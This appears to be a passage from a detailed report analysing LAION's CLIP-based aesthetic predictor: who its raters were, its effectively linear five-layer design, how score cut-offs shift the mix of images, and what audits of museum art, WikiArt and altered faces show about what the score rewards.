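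Differences between the datasets could also contribute to a preference for photorealism. If photographs scored higher on average than AI-generated pictures and logos, the model could have reduced its errors by learning to tell them apart, and would then have given higher scores to anything that looked like a photograph. The large number of contest photographs cannot by itself explain the preference, because AVA also contains badly rated ones.

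### How narrow the group was

Tens of thousands of people probably voted on the photographs in AVA, and no small group dominated the result. Buschek and Thorp found that the site's 50 most active reviewers had given more than 7.5 million reviews. Most of these must be votes, because they average around 150,000 per person, and the most active commenter in AVA wrote only 24,232 comments. Even if all of them were votes on AVA photographs, they would make up about 14% of the dataset's votes, compared with 87.4% for the top 50 raters in SAC.

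In other ways, the raters do look like a narrow group. Of the 41 top reviewers on DPChallenge who shared their location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Buschek and Thorp describe them as mostly middle-aged photography enthusiasts from small American cities. But these were the most dedicated users, at least a decade after Murray and colleagues collected their data, and the thousands of occasional voters may have been more varied. Taylor and colleagues also point out that less than a third of the world's population was online at the time. That is weak evidence of who used one particular website, and the fact that the site was in English is probably a better clue.

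Of the five contests with the most votes per photograph, four involved nudes or lingerie, which suggests what many voters wanted to look at. The extra votes would not have raised the photographs' scores, since Schuhmann used averages.

The best evidence about SAC's raters is Pressman's description of his users as mostly Western AI enthusiasts, although he had not surveyed them. The identities of the 18 logo raters are unknown. Taylor and colleagues expect them to have had similar biases, which is plausible for LAION volunteers but still a guess.

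The sample was narrow mainly because the raters had similar interests and probably similar backgrounds. Almost all of them had joined an online community for making pictures or building AI, and nobody had tried to recruit people from outside. Adding another 20,000 DPChallenge voters would have made the averages slightly more precise without broadening the sample.

Taylor and colleagues go further and argue that LAION designed the predictor to the taste of "one particular white, western, man", namely Schuhmann. The training data do not support this if it means the scores reproduce his personal preferences. There is no evidence that he rated any of the images, and even if he was one of the 18 volunteers who rated logos, the logos made up only 6% of the training images. He judged different versions of the model by eye, but each was trained on other people's ratings. If those raters consistently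 preferred mountains to abstract paintings, he could not have reversed that by picking the version he liked best.

His decisions about the data may have mattered more than his choice of model. By including SAC and the logos at full weight, he gave about 300 people 40% of the influence over a model that could otherwise have learned almost entirely from DPChallenge. Anyone could test how much difference this made by fitting the same kind of model to AVA alone and checking which of LAION's images still score above 5. Until someone does, it seems fairer to say that one man decided how to combine the tastes of three groups and gave fewer than 70 people more than a third of the influence.

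## How a linear score turns ratings into a filter

The predictor takes only a few steps to score an image. First, CLIP ViT-L/14 turns the image into its embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The program then divides each number by the length of the embedding (the square root of the sum of the squares), so that every image has an embedding of length 1. If $f$ is this normalized embedding, the aesthetic score is

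$$s = w \cdot f + b = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{768} f_{768} + b$$

The 768 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every image. The filter keeps an image if its score $s$ exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 5.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, and the predictor used weights of 3 and −1 and a constant of 5. An image at (0.6, 0.8) would score 1.8 − 0.8 + 5 = 6 and pass. One at (−0.6, 0.8) would score −1.8 − 0.8 + 5 = 2.4 and fail.

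The ratings influence the score only through $w$ and $b$. Training looks for the values that minimize the average squared error on the rated images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w \cdot f_i + b - r_i\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of rated images, and $r_i$ is the average rating of image $i$. A copy of Schuhmann's training script on Hugging Face goes through the images 50 times in batches of 256, adjusting the weights after each batch. It sets aside 5% of the images for testing and saves the version with the lowest error on them. Training does not change CLIP.

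### Five layers that amount to one

Schuhmann calls the predictor a simple linear model, Taylor and colleagues call it a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier* documentation calls it a "Linear MLP". An MLP is a neural network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers. Between layers, it normally applies a simple operation called an activation function, which keeps the network from being linear. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

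IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, which loads the published V2 weights, has five layers that take the 768 numbers to 1,024, then 128, 64, 16 and finally 1. The lines that would add a ReLU are commented out, as they are in another copy of the network on Hugging Face.

Without activation functions, the extra layers add nothing to what the model can express. The first layer computes $W_1 f + b_1$, where $W_1$ is a table of weights and $b_1$ a list of constants. The second layer applies its own weights and constants to the result:

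$$W_2(W_1 f + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1) f + (W_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

The right-hand side is again one set of weights times $f$, plus constants. Repeating the step for the other three layers leaves 768 weights and one constant. The code also uses dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers passing between layers to zero during training. This may affect which weights training produces, but dropout is off when the model scores images.

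The five layers contain 927,969 parameters, but with no activations between them, they compute a linear function that needs only 769. At four bytes each, the 927,969 parameters would take up 3.71 megabytes, which is the size of the V2 file in camenduru's copy of the *improved-aesthetic-predictor* repository. We can't confirm from the file size that the activations are missing, because a ReLU has no weights to store, and a file labeled "relu" in the same repository is just as large. But the V2 file has "linear" in its name, which agrees with the code and with Schuhmann's description.

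### Crowson's regression

Crowson had tried the same idea six months before V2. On 18 December 2021, posting as RiversHaveWings (2021), she described computing CLIP embeddings for the around 220,000 photographs in AVA's training portion and fitting an ordinary linear regression to their average ratings. She used a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/16. The regression gave her "a direction in CLIP latent space", and ratings tend to rise as embeddings move along it.

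Crowson used the direction to push generated pictures towards higher scores, not to filter a dataset. Her examples were "a datura witch" and some variants of *Starry Night*. Someone replied to suggest a more flexible, nonlinear model, which they said worked well on CLIP embeddings with about 1,000 labels. Crowson doubted that her software could handle so many photographs that way.

OpenAI soon followed Crowson's procedure in its paper on the image generator DALL·E 2, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), to evaluate the aesthetic quality of generated images automatically. This version used AVA's average ratings and CLIP ViT-L/14, so it differed from LAION's V2 mainly in leaving out SAC and the logos. Crowson's models for SAC came later. Their weights, linked from the software library perceptor, are dated 29 June 2022, four days after V2's repository.

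### What CLIP contributes

A weighted sum can work only if the embedding already contains information related to people's ratings. In *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022) tested how much of this information CLIP contains. They fitted one linear regression to AVA's average ratings using a small version of CLIP, and another using a similar network trained to name the objects in pictures. They then compared the predicted and actual rankings of unseen photographs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.68 with CLIP and 0.57 with the object classifier.

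Their explanation is that a network trained to name objects benefits from ignoring lighting and contrast, because a dog should get the same label in any light. The text that accompanies web images contains much more than the names of objects. It may describe a portrait as black-and-white or a sunset as beautiful, so CLIP has to pick up on these qualities to match images with text.

CLIP had also trained on far more images, which might have explained the gap, so the researchers compared smaller CLIP-style models with an object classifier trained on about 14 million images. The CLIP-style models reached correlations of 0.62 when trained on 12 million images and 0.66 when trained on 15 million, while the object classifier reached 0.55. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a study of image ratings in several domains, found a similar advantage. Replacing object classification with CLIP's training raised the average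 correlation from about 0.60 to 0.71 for one type of network, while changing the type of network made little difference.

CLIP can rank photographs without being trained on ratings. Hentschel and colleagues measured how similar each photograph's embedding was to those of "a outstanding picture" and "a horrible picture", then subtracted one similarity from the other. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the voters' order. The method was not completely independent of the voters, because AVA's training ratings were used to choose the two adjectives. Still, much of what looks like the raters' taste in the predictor may come from an association that CLIP had already learned from web pages. The ratings then determined how to combine CLIP's features.

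The predictor also cannot learn to reward something raters care about if CLIP's embedding does not represent it. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, looked for single directions in embeddings that sort images by properties such as age or crowd size. With a small version of CLIP, they could sort faces by age very well (a correlation of 0.81 or 0.92, depending on the dataset) but could hardly sort heads by how far they tilted to one side (0.02). If raters consistently disliked tilted heads, a linear model on those embeddings could barely learn that preference. LAION used a larger version of CLIP, which may have different gaps.

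Some information may be lost before the picture reaches CLIP. Hentschel and colleagues describe the usual preparation, which shrinks the image and crops it to a central square of 224 by 224 pixels. This removes fine detail and the sides of a wide panorama, both of which voters in a photography contest may have rewarded.

### One direction for every picture

Because every normalized embedding has length 1, the score has a simple geometric meaning. If $\theta$ is the angle between an image's embedding and the weights, then

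$$s = \lVert w \rVert \cos\theta + b$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the list of weights. The score is therefore a rescaled cosine similarity, the same measure LAION had used to check whether images matched their alt text. The difference is that the earlier filter compared each image with its own text, while the aesthetic filter compares all of them with one fixed list of numbers. It is as if every image on the web had to match the same caption.

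No short caption seems to predict the ratings well. Sonthalia and colleagues tried 100 pairs of opposing descriptions and reached a correlation of only 0.41 with AVA's ratings, compared with 0.72 for a regression. LAION also published the average embedding of the images at each level of its earlier aesthetic scores, to help people search for images and steer generators.

Because the predictor scores along a fixed direction, the same change in the embedding always changes the score by the same amount. If CLIP represented soft focus by the same shift in every picture, the predictor would have to reward it everywhere or nowhere, even if people liked it in portraits and disliked it in photographs of buildings. A network with working ReLUs could learn the exception. In practice, the predictor is less restricted than this, because CLIP is itself a large nonlinear network. It may represent a blurred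 background behind a face quite differently from a blurred building, which would let the predictor score the two differently.

The weights also don't separate what a picture shows from how well it was made, so a popular subject can make up for poor technique in the weighted sum. Gilley's blog post *Aesthetics are Semantically Linear* (2025) gives an example that is easier to interpret than CLIP's unnamed numbers. Gilley had a language model write descriptions that separated the pictures a person liked from those they disliked, then score each picture from 0 to 1 on every description. Gilley used these scores to fit a linear regression to the person's ratings, which were on a scale from 1 to 5.

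For one rater, "scenic or aesthetically pleasing subjects" had a weight of 1.67, "amateurish or snapshot quality" had −1.21, and "high photographic quality" had only 0.03. By these weights, an amateurish snapshot of a scenic subject gains 0.46 points, while a technically excellent photograph of something dull gains 0.03. The descriptions overlap, so the individual weights may not mean much, but they show how such a formula can let an appealing subject outweigh poor quality. LAION's predictor can do the same, but its weights are unlabeled, so reading them wouldn't reveal it.

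Sonthalia and colleagues took the direction that best sorted AVA's photographs by rating and applied it to photographs of crowds. In one set of 316, photographs with higher aesthetic scores tended to contain more people, with a correlation of 0.49. The correlation was 0.22 in a second set and zero in a third, so the pattern is probably specific to the first set and not a sign that AVA's voters generally preferred crowds. Still, filtering the first set for beauty would have unintentionally favored more crowded pictures.

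### Choosing the model by eye

Schuhmann chose the linear model over networks with ReLUs by eye, giving up some accuracy on the ratings, though probably not much. Sonthalia and colleagues compared linear models with small nonlinear networks on AVA and found average correlations of 0.65 and 0.69, respectively, across seven kinds of embedding. There was also good reason not to choose by error alone, because the errors were measured on contest photographs, AI-generated pictures and logos, while the predictor was meant to sort web images. A more flexible model might have learned quirks of the rated sets.

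Even linear models can transfer badly. When Sonthalia and colleagues used the direction they had learned from AVA to sort KonIQ-10k, another set of rated photographs, the correlation was only 0.45, against 0.79 for one learned from KonIQ-10k itself. Part of this gap may come from the ratings, because KonIQ-10k was made for research on image quality and its raters may have judged different things.

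The error figures may also be less informative than they sound. The training script checks the model on the last 5% of the images in its data file. If the file listed the three rating sets one after another, all of these images would have come from the same set. Schuhmann may have shuffled the images beforehand, which the script would not show.

Looking at LAION's own images was a sensible test, and probably the only quick one, since the web images had no ratings apart from those of the logos. But only one person judged the results, and that person knew which model had produced them. An ugly picture near the top of a ranking is also much easier to notice than the absence of a good kind of picture. Schuhmann would have had to search the low-scoring images to find what was missing. LAION published samples from the whole range of scores, sorted into 40 groups, but each group contained about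 59 million images on average.

The camenduru copy of the repository includes a linear model and a ReLU model, both trained on AVA and the logos. Anyone could still check how much the choice between them mattered by scoring the same web images with both and counting how many pass the cut-off with only one.

### How averages and cut-offs change the mix

LAION's predictor learned from ratings between 1 and 10, so its scores have a scale, which makes a cut-off of 5 look natural. However, the formula does not keep scores between 1 and 10, and a 5 from the predictor is not quite the same as a 5 from people. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 paper also describes a linear model, but one fitted to 15,000 choices between pairs of images. Its scores can be used to predict which of two images people would probably prefer, but they have no natural cut-off, because adding 3 to all of them would not change the predictions.

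Predicted ratings bunch towards the middle because a model that can only partly predict the ratings reduces its squared error by predicting values closer to the average. In Hentschel and colleagues' regression, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.69, so photographs that voters rated two points above the average would get predictions only about one point above it, on average. A cut-off of 6.5 is therefore stricter when applied to the predictor's scores than to people's ratings.

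With a cut-off, a small scoring error can also decide whether an image is kept. Hentschel and colleagues' regression put 80% of the test photographs on the correct side of 5, but accepting every photograph would have been right 70% of the time, since 70% had ratings above 5. These were contest photographs, the same kind the regression had trained on, so the error rate on ordinary web images could well be higher. Unless the developers also use the scores in some other way, an image that passes at 5.1 counts as much in training as one at 6.9.

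Averaging can filter out pictures that divide people. Suppose half the raters give an image a 9 and the other half give it a 1. Its average is 5, so it fails a cut-off of "above 5". Another image gets 5.5 from everyone (allowing half points) and passes, although nobody likes it much. If the rule were "5 or higher", as in LAION's announcement, the first image would just pass, but one more rating of 1 would exclude it.

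More generally, if a share $p$ of raters give an image a 9 and the rest give it a 1, its average is $1 + 8p$. The average exceeds 5 only if more than half of the raters give the image a 9, and exceeds 6.5 only if more than about 69% do. Most of the web images in LAION-5B had no ratings, so the predictor could only estimate an average from their embeddings. The images at risk of being filtered out are therefore those resembling kinds of picture that divided the raters. An odd picture of a popular kind would probably still pass.

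The cut-off determines how strongly a difference in average scores affects the mix. As another invented example, suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of images in two styles. The scores in each style follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the average score is 5.3 for style A and 4.8 for style B.

| Cut-off | Share of A kept | Share of B kept | A images per B image |
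|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 91% | 69% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 69% | 37% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 12% | 2.3% | 5.3 |
| 6.5 | 2.3% | 0.23% | 9.9 |

The styles differ by half a point in every row, but A's share of the remaining images rises from about 65% at a cut-off of 5 to about 91% at 6.5. This happens because a bell curve falls off faster further from its center, and style B's center is further from the cut-off. With these numbers, the ratio of A to B among images at a given score quadruples with each additional point.

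Even a mild imbalance at a cut-off of 5 matters when it affects hundreds of millions of images, and it could become severe if developers later choose a higher cut-off.

Even two styles with the same average score can pass a filter at very different rates. Suppose both average 4.9, but one has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the other 0.6. A cut-off of 5 keeps nearly equal shares, 45% and 43%. At a cut-off of 6.5, images in the first style pass about six times as often as those in the second.

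If CLIP captures less of what separates the best pictures of a certain kind from the worst, the predictor would give most of them similar, middling scores. Few would reach the top, even if people like that kind of picture as much as any other. Fashion images may be such a case. In *XPASS-Vis*, they had the lowest correlation between predicted and actual ratings of any domain, with every network tested. One explanation the study offers is that the networks had seen relatively few fashion images in training.

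## What the score rewards

The predictor's 768 weights have no labels, so the practical way to learn what raises the score is to run it on images that someone has already described or altered. Researchers did this in several ways in 2026 and reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile. Taylor and colleagues and Xu both linked high scores to realistic or undamaged pictures. However, the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on a new image generator from the Chinese technology company Baidu, states that the predictor overrates anime, which is rarely photorealistic.

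### Pictures and objects in a museum

Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The museum's records list each image's department, along with details such as medium and artist, so the researchers could see which kinds of art scored well. The table shows 11 of the 19 departments, with percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Department | Images | Median score | At 6 or more | At 6.5 or more |
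|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8.2%) | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 (0.7%) | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4.1%) | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 (3.9%) | 49 |
| Modern and Contemporary Art | 865 | 4.73 | 11 (1.3%) | 1 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) | 1 |
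| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas, and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) | 0 |

Only 177 images, or 0.07% of the collection, reached 6.5. They are 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors, 15 photographs, two drawings, a piece of stained glass and a tempera painting. Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige, Japanese printmakers known for their landscapes, made 55 of the 177. The American landscape painter William Trost Richards comes next with six. When the researchers looked through the group, they mostly saw realistic landscapes and portraits.

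Taylor and colleagues emphasize that no African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian, Islamic, ancient West Asian, or Greek and Roman work reached 6.5. With a pass rate this low, a zero is weak evidence about a small department. At the museum's average rate, the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania would have had only about four passing images. If each image had passed or failed independently, a department of this size would have none about once in 80 times. Two artists account for almost a third of the passes, so the passes were not independent, and a zero is less surprising than that figure suggests.

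The counts of images scoring at least 6 are much harder to explain by chance. About 1.3% of the museum's images scored that high. At that rate, the same department would have had about 82 such images, but it had none. Greek and Roman art would have had about 395, but it had seven.

The departments score differently, but they differ in what they contain as well as where it was made. European Sculpture and Decorative Arts, which is mostly three-dimensional, has nearly the same median as the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania (4.72 and 4.71), and a smaller share of images scoring 6 or more than Islamic Art. Greek and Roman Art has the lowest median in the museum. That would be surprising if the score ranked cultures by traditional Western taste, since Western critics treated classical sculpture as a model for centuries.

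A simpler explanation is that the predictor may be scoring the photograph more than the vase. The museum's photograph often shows a vase alone in front of a plain background, much like a product photograph from an online shop. People who like the vase might still find the photograph dull.

The preference for flat pictures that Taylor and colleagues point to can't be the whole explanation, since only 0.7% of the images in Drawings and Prints scored 6 or higher, compared with 21% in European Paintings. Many drawings and prints have little or no color, or show a single figure on bare paper, which may have lowered their scores.

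To test for a cultural preference, researchers would need to compare paintings with paintings, for example Persian and Indian court scenes with European ones. The department medians don't allow this comparison because they mix painted pages with bowls and carpets. The Japanese prints show that non-Western pictures can score very well, but many of them are landscapes, a subject that also scores well in Western art.

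The museum results therefore give only weak support to the taste view on the question of culture. Even without a cultural preference, the filter could have affected cultures unequally. If a museum represents some cultures mainly through objects and others mainly through paintings, the filter will remove more images of the cultures represented through objects. The medians suggest this would happen even at the cut-off of 5 that Stable Diffusion's developers used. The median is below 5 in 15 of the 19 departments, so more than half of the images in each of those departments would have failed.

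### Cityscapes and abstract paintings

The audit's second collection, WikiArt, avoids much of the problem with objects. It is a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia of visual art, and Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 works from it. Most of the artists are Western and worked between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s, so the collection is of little use for comparing cultures, but it allows a better comparison of subjects and styles.

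| Genre or style | Works | Median score | At 6 or more | At 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 47% | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 40% | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 35% | 3.8% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 6% | 0.2% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% | 0% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 38% | 4.9% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 39% | 5.9% |
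| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 9% | 0.5% |
| Abstract expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0.3% | 0% |

The clearest result is that abstract art scored low. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6, while more than a third of the landscapes did. This is difficult to explain if the predictor only measures technical quality, because WikiArt's abstract paintings are finished works by established artists. The raters had seen very little art of this kind, so the low scores may come from CLIP's associations as much as from anything the raters disliked.

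Cityscapes have the highest scores, but much of their lead comes from Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two painters known for their pictures of Paris streets. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of Cortès's 214 works and 168 of Blanchard's 170, and their median scores were 7.09 and 6.94. Together they painted about 0.5% of the collection and 16% of the works that reached 6.5. If WikiArt lists all their pictures as cityscapes, 3.9% of the remaining cityscapes reached 6.5, almost the same share as for landscapes.

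Much more famous artists did far worse. Only one of Pablo Picasso's 762 works reached 6.5, and none of Andy Warhol's 107 or Salvador Dalí's 479 did. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a lack of realism. That makes sense for Picasso's cubist works, but Dalí often painted impossible scenes with almost photographic precision. His median score of 5.17 suggests that realistic technique is not enough for a high score if the scene is strange, though the collection may also include many of his drawings and prints.

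The contrast with Cortès is striking partly because the cut-off is high. Picasso's median is 5.51 and Warhol's is 5.22, so most works by all three famous artists would pass a cut-off of 5. Abstract paintings have a median of 4.94, so a cut-off of 5 would remove slightly more than half of them.

Only three of 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or higher, which complicates Taylor and colleagues' argument about the male gaze. If the predictor simply rewarded pictures of women's bodies, more of these paintings should have scored well. The predictor may still favor clothed women, or women in photographs. Many of the nudes may also be in modern styles that score poorly for other reasons.

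### Changing one face at a time

Xu's experiment isolated skin tone by changing it within the same photograph. Different pictures, such as a cityscape and an abstract painting, vary in too many ways to show the effect of one feature. The experiment used 210 photographs from FairFace, a public set of real faces labeled by seven racial and ethnic groups. A program lightened and darkened the skin in each photograph by 5, 10 and 15 points on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. With the originals, this made 1,470 images.

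Xu then subtracted the original's score from the score of each altered version and summarized the differences in two numbers. The fidelity index measures how much the score falls when the skin gets lighter or darker, and is positive if the original scores highest. The asymmetry is positive if lighter versions score higher than darker ones, and negative if they score lower.

For the real faces, the fidelity index was +0.074, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.090. The asymmetry was +0.032, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.059, which suggests a slight tilt towards lighter skin. Both numbers are small compared with the 1.17-point gap between the medians for European Paintings and Islamic Art, which is about 16 times the fidelity index. An effect of this size would change a filter's result only for photographs that score very close to the cut-off.

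As controls, Xu made three other kinds of change to the same photographs, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

| Change to the 210 real photographs | Fidelity index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lightness of the skin | +0.074 | 0.057 to 0.090 |
| Lightness of everything except the skin | +0.060 | 0.041 to 0.079 |
| Hue of the whole image | +0.032 | 0.017 to 0.047 |
| Blur over the whole image | +0.436 | 0.407 to 0.465 |

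Changing everything except the skin lowered the score about 0.81 times as much as changing the skin did. The interval for this ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.19, so the two reductions could be equal, or the first could be little more than half the second. This comparison is Xu's main evidence for a fidelity preference.

Another possible explanation is that the predictor reacts to mismatched lighting. It receives one image at a time, without the original, so it can only respond to something visible in the altered version. Lightening only the skin or only the background makes a face and its surroundings look as if different lamps had lit them. Changing the brightness of the whole photograph by the same amount would help to separate the two explanations, but Xu's placebo tests did not include this. The comparison also gives little evidence about the slight tilt towards lighter skin, because Xu reports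 only the fidelity index for the placebo changes. The same tilt might appear when the background gets lighter.

The artificial faces gave a very different result. Xu used Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of the generator, to make 54 pictures of people with six skin tones, then altered them in the same way. The fidelity index was practically zero (−0.005), and the asymmetry was −0.211, meaning the scores favoured darker skin much more strongly than they had favoured lighter skin in real faces. When Xu repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of four candidates, the chosen skin was about one step darker on a six-step scale than with random choice, while real faces showed no detectable shift.

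Xu considers the result for artificial faces an artifact of how the generator draws different skin tones, with lighting and composition changing along with them. That could distort a comparison between different generated pictures, but it is a less convincing explanation here, because each picture was compared with altered copies of itself that kept the same composition. Perhaps the generator makes skin too bright or shiny, so that darkening it improves the picture. The result also weakens the case for a general "fidelity preference", because moving a generated picture away from its original version did not consistently lower the score.

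The experiment makes it unlikely that the predictor strongly prefers lighter or darker skin in real photographs. The predictor's responses did not differ reliably between the seven groups, but with only 30 faces per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Because it changed only skin lightness, it could also have missed a bias in how the predictor scores people of different races. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of later scoring models trained on human preferences, found that using two of them to steer a generator turned diverse subjects into white ones.

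Xu also tried to test body shape by stretching or narrowing the torsos in 54 generated pictures. The original shape scored best, but the scores depended on how visibly distorted the pictures were and had almost no relation to body width. Xu therefore makes no claim about whether thinner or heavier people score higher.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, altered a much wider range of features. They used a neural network to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 celebrity photographs, which produced 16,000 images. For four of the five preference models they tested, "attractive" had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. It wasn't among the five strongest for LAION's predictor, which were blond hair (0.37), a pointy nose (0.35), earrings (0.34), arched eyebrows (0.32)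 and a mustache (−0.31).

Mannering and colleagues see "no discernible pattern" in this list. But blond hair, earrings, arched eyebrows and the absence of a mustache are probably all more common among women than men in a set of celebrity photographs. The predictor may have a mild preference for feminine faces, which would fit what Taylor and colleagues found in LAION's captions. The evidence is thin, because "male" was one of the 40 attributes and missed the top five. The correlations are modest and don't measure how many points an attribute adds, and some edits may have come out better than others. Still, the list seems to reflect conventions about appearance more than a response to damaged photographs.

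### How well the score agrees with other people

These tests show what changes the score but not whether people would agree with it. Baidu's engineers checked this because they needed a scorer to select training images for their own generator. They collected 1,000 images in proportions they considered realistic, with 49% photographs, 23% illustrations and anime, 11% posters and graphic design, and the rest mostly mixed web images and film photography. People with professional backgrounds in art, design and photography then compared two images at a time and chose the "more aesthetically pleasing" one. A tournament that kept pairing images with similar results turned these choices into levels from 1 to 10.

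LAION's predictor agreed only weakly with the professionals. Spearman's rank correlation between its scores and their levels was 0.29, and Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.31. The scores therefore account for about 10% of the variation in the professionals' levels (0.31 squared).

Baidu's scorer reached 0.74 and 0.76, but the company had built the benchmark and was using it to promote the scorer. It had also trained the scorer on judgments collected with the same tournament method. Two scorers from other groups, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, offer a fairer comparison, although Baidu had used ArtiMuse as the starting point for its own. Their rank correlations with the professionals were 0.43 and 0.45, so the professionals' order was hard for other scorers to predict too, though LAION's predictor did worst.

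It is unclear how much of the disagreement reflects taste. A similar regression by Hentschel and colleagues reached a rank correlation of 0.68 on contest photographs, where it was predicting the same kind of ratings it had learned from. Baidu used different kinds of images and different judges. The predictor may have poorly predicted how its original raters would score anime and posters, or it may have predicted their scores correctly while Baidu's professionals disagreed with them. Many of Baidu's judges came from Chinese art academies, and all had passed a test of aesthetic judgment before taking part, so they were not an average group either. To separate the two explanations, some DPChallenge voters or users of Pressman's bot would have to rate Baidu's images.

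Two tests on generated images found somewhat better agreement. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generators that combine several reference pictures, compared the predictor with people's ratings of visual quality for 168 images. V2 had a rank correlation of 0.44 and a Pearson correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.38 and 0.42 for the older V1. With so few images, V2's true rank correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.55, so its lead over V1 may not mean much. OpenAI's GPT-5, a far larger model, matched people's ratings more closely (0.63 and 0.57).

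*HPSv3* (2025), which introduces another preference model, measured how often various scorers choose the same picture from a pair as people do. An "Aesthetic Score Predictor", presumably LAION's, agreed with people 57% to 60% of the time on three sets of pairs and 77% on a fourth, where guessing would give 50% on each. The paper's own model agreed 67% to 85% of the time, but the comparison is unfair to the predictor because people often choose the picture that better matches the prompt, which the predictor isn't given.

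The makers' account holds only if the predictor sorts images much as a person would, and these figures support that only loosely. The predictor could still be a useful filter for very bad images, because a scorer can put the middle of a ranking in nearly random order and still give the worst pictures low scores. Correlations over a whole set don't measure how well it does this, and pairs of generated pictures contain few examples of the junk that LAION wanted to remove.

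### Photorealism and anime

Baidu's claim about anime is much less well supported than the correlations. The report shows a few hand-picked images with their scores and their ranks within Baidu's own dataset. One anime picture and two casual snapshots ranked higher than Baidu's engineers thought they should. The report gives no average score for anime, so the one anime picture might be an exception.

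Baidu says the bias is unsurprising because the predictor's training data came from communities that make AI-generated images, but most of the training images were contest photographs. Baidu also says the predictor overrates AI-generated images in general. If so, this would have had little effect on LAION-5B, which LAION collected before such images were common on the web, but it could affect newer datasets.

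Even if the predictor does give anime high scores, this conflicts less with Taylor and colleagues' results than it seems to. Their collections contained little or no anime, and Baidu did not show scores for abstract paintings or museum vases. An anime portrait could score lower than a Paris street by Cortès and still score higher than most other images on the web.

"Photorealism" also seems too narrow a term for what Taylor and colleagues found. Woodblock prints, which typically have clear outlines and areas of flat color, much like anime, make up a third of the museum's top images. Impressionist paintings, with their loose, visible brushwork, have about the same median score as Realist ones. The museum's photographs have a lower median than its European paintings (5.40 and 5.73), although many are old and may be faded or colorless.

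More of the evidence fits the idea that the predictor rewards conventionally attractive pictures of recognizable people and places. Hokusai's landscapes, Cortès's streets and many anime pictures fit this description, while abstract paintings and photographs of single objects do not. Taylor and colleagues found a similar pattern in a random sample, where all 27 images that scored at least 6.5 showed landscapes or nature, cities, or people, and half of the 40 that scored below 5.5 showed inanimate objects. Nobody has tested this description directly, and terms like "conventionally attractive" are loose enough to cover many kinds of pictures.

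If this is roughly right, each of the three views explains part of the score. The score penalizes blur heavily, as the makers would want from a tool for removing poor images. The low scores of abstract art reflect a preference about what pictures should show, which supports the critics. Unrealistic art often scores poorly, as the realism view holds, but that view does not easily explain the scores of the prints and the anime.

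This preference may be common well beyond the raters of 2022. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested later preference models trained on other people's choices. They asked image generators for deliberately unattractive pictures, with features such as poor lighting or clashing colors, and found that the preference models often gave higher scores to a prettier picture that didn't match the request. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while attractive AI-generated pictures typically score between 10 and 15 on its scale.

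So the dislike of difficult art probably comes from more than just contest photographers and the users of one Discord bot. But HPSv3's raters weren't representative of people in general either. Guo and colleagues point out that 89% of them were between 18 and 40, and that they had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify. The developers then trained the model only on pairs of pictures on which nearly all the raters agreed, which would have removed many of the pictures that divide people.

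## What the filter kept and what it discarded

With a cut-off of 5, the filter removed about 1.77 billion of the 2.37 billion images with English captions. Schuhmann lists the sizes of all six V2 subsets, and dividing each size by 2.37 billion gives the share of images that passed that cut-off.

| Minimum score | Images | Share of scored images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
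| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
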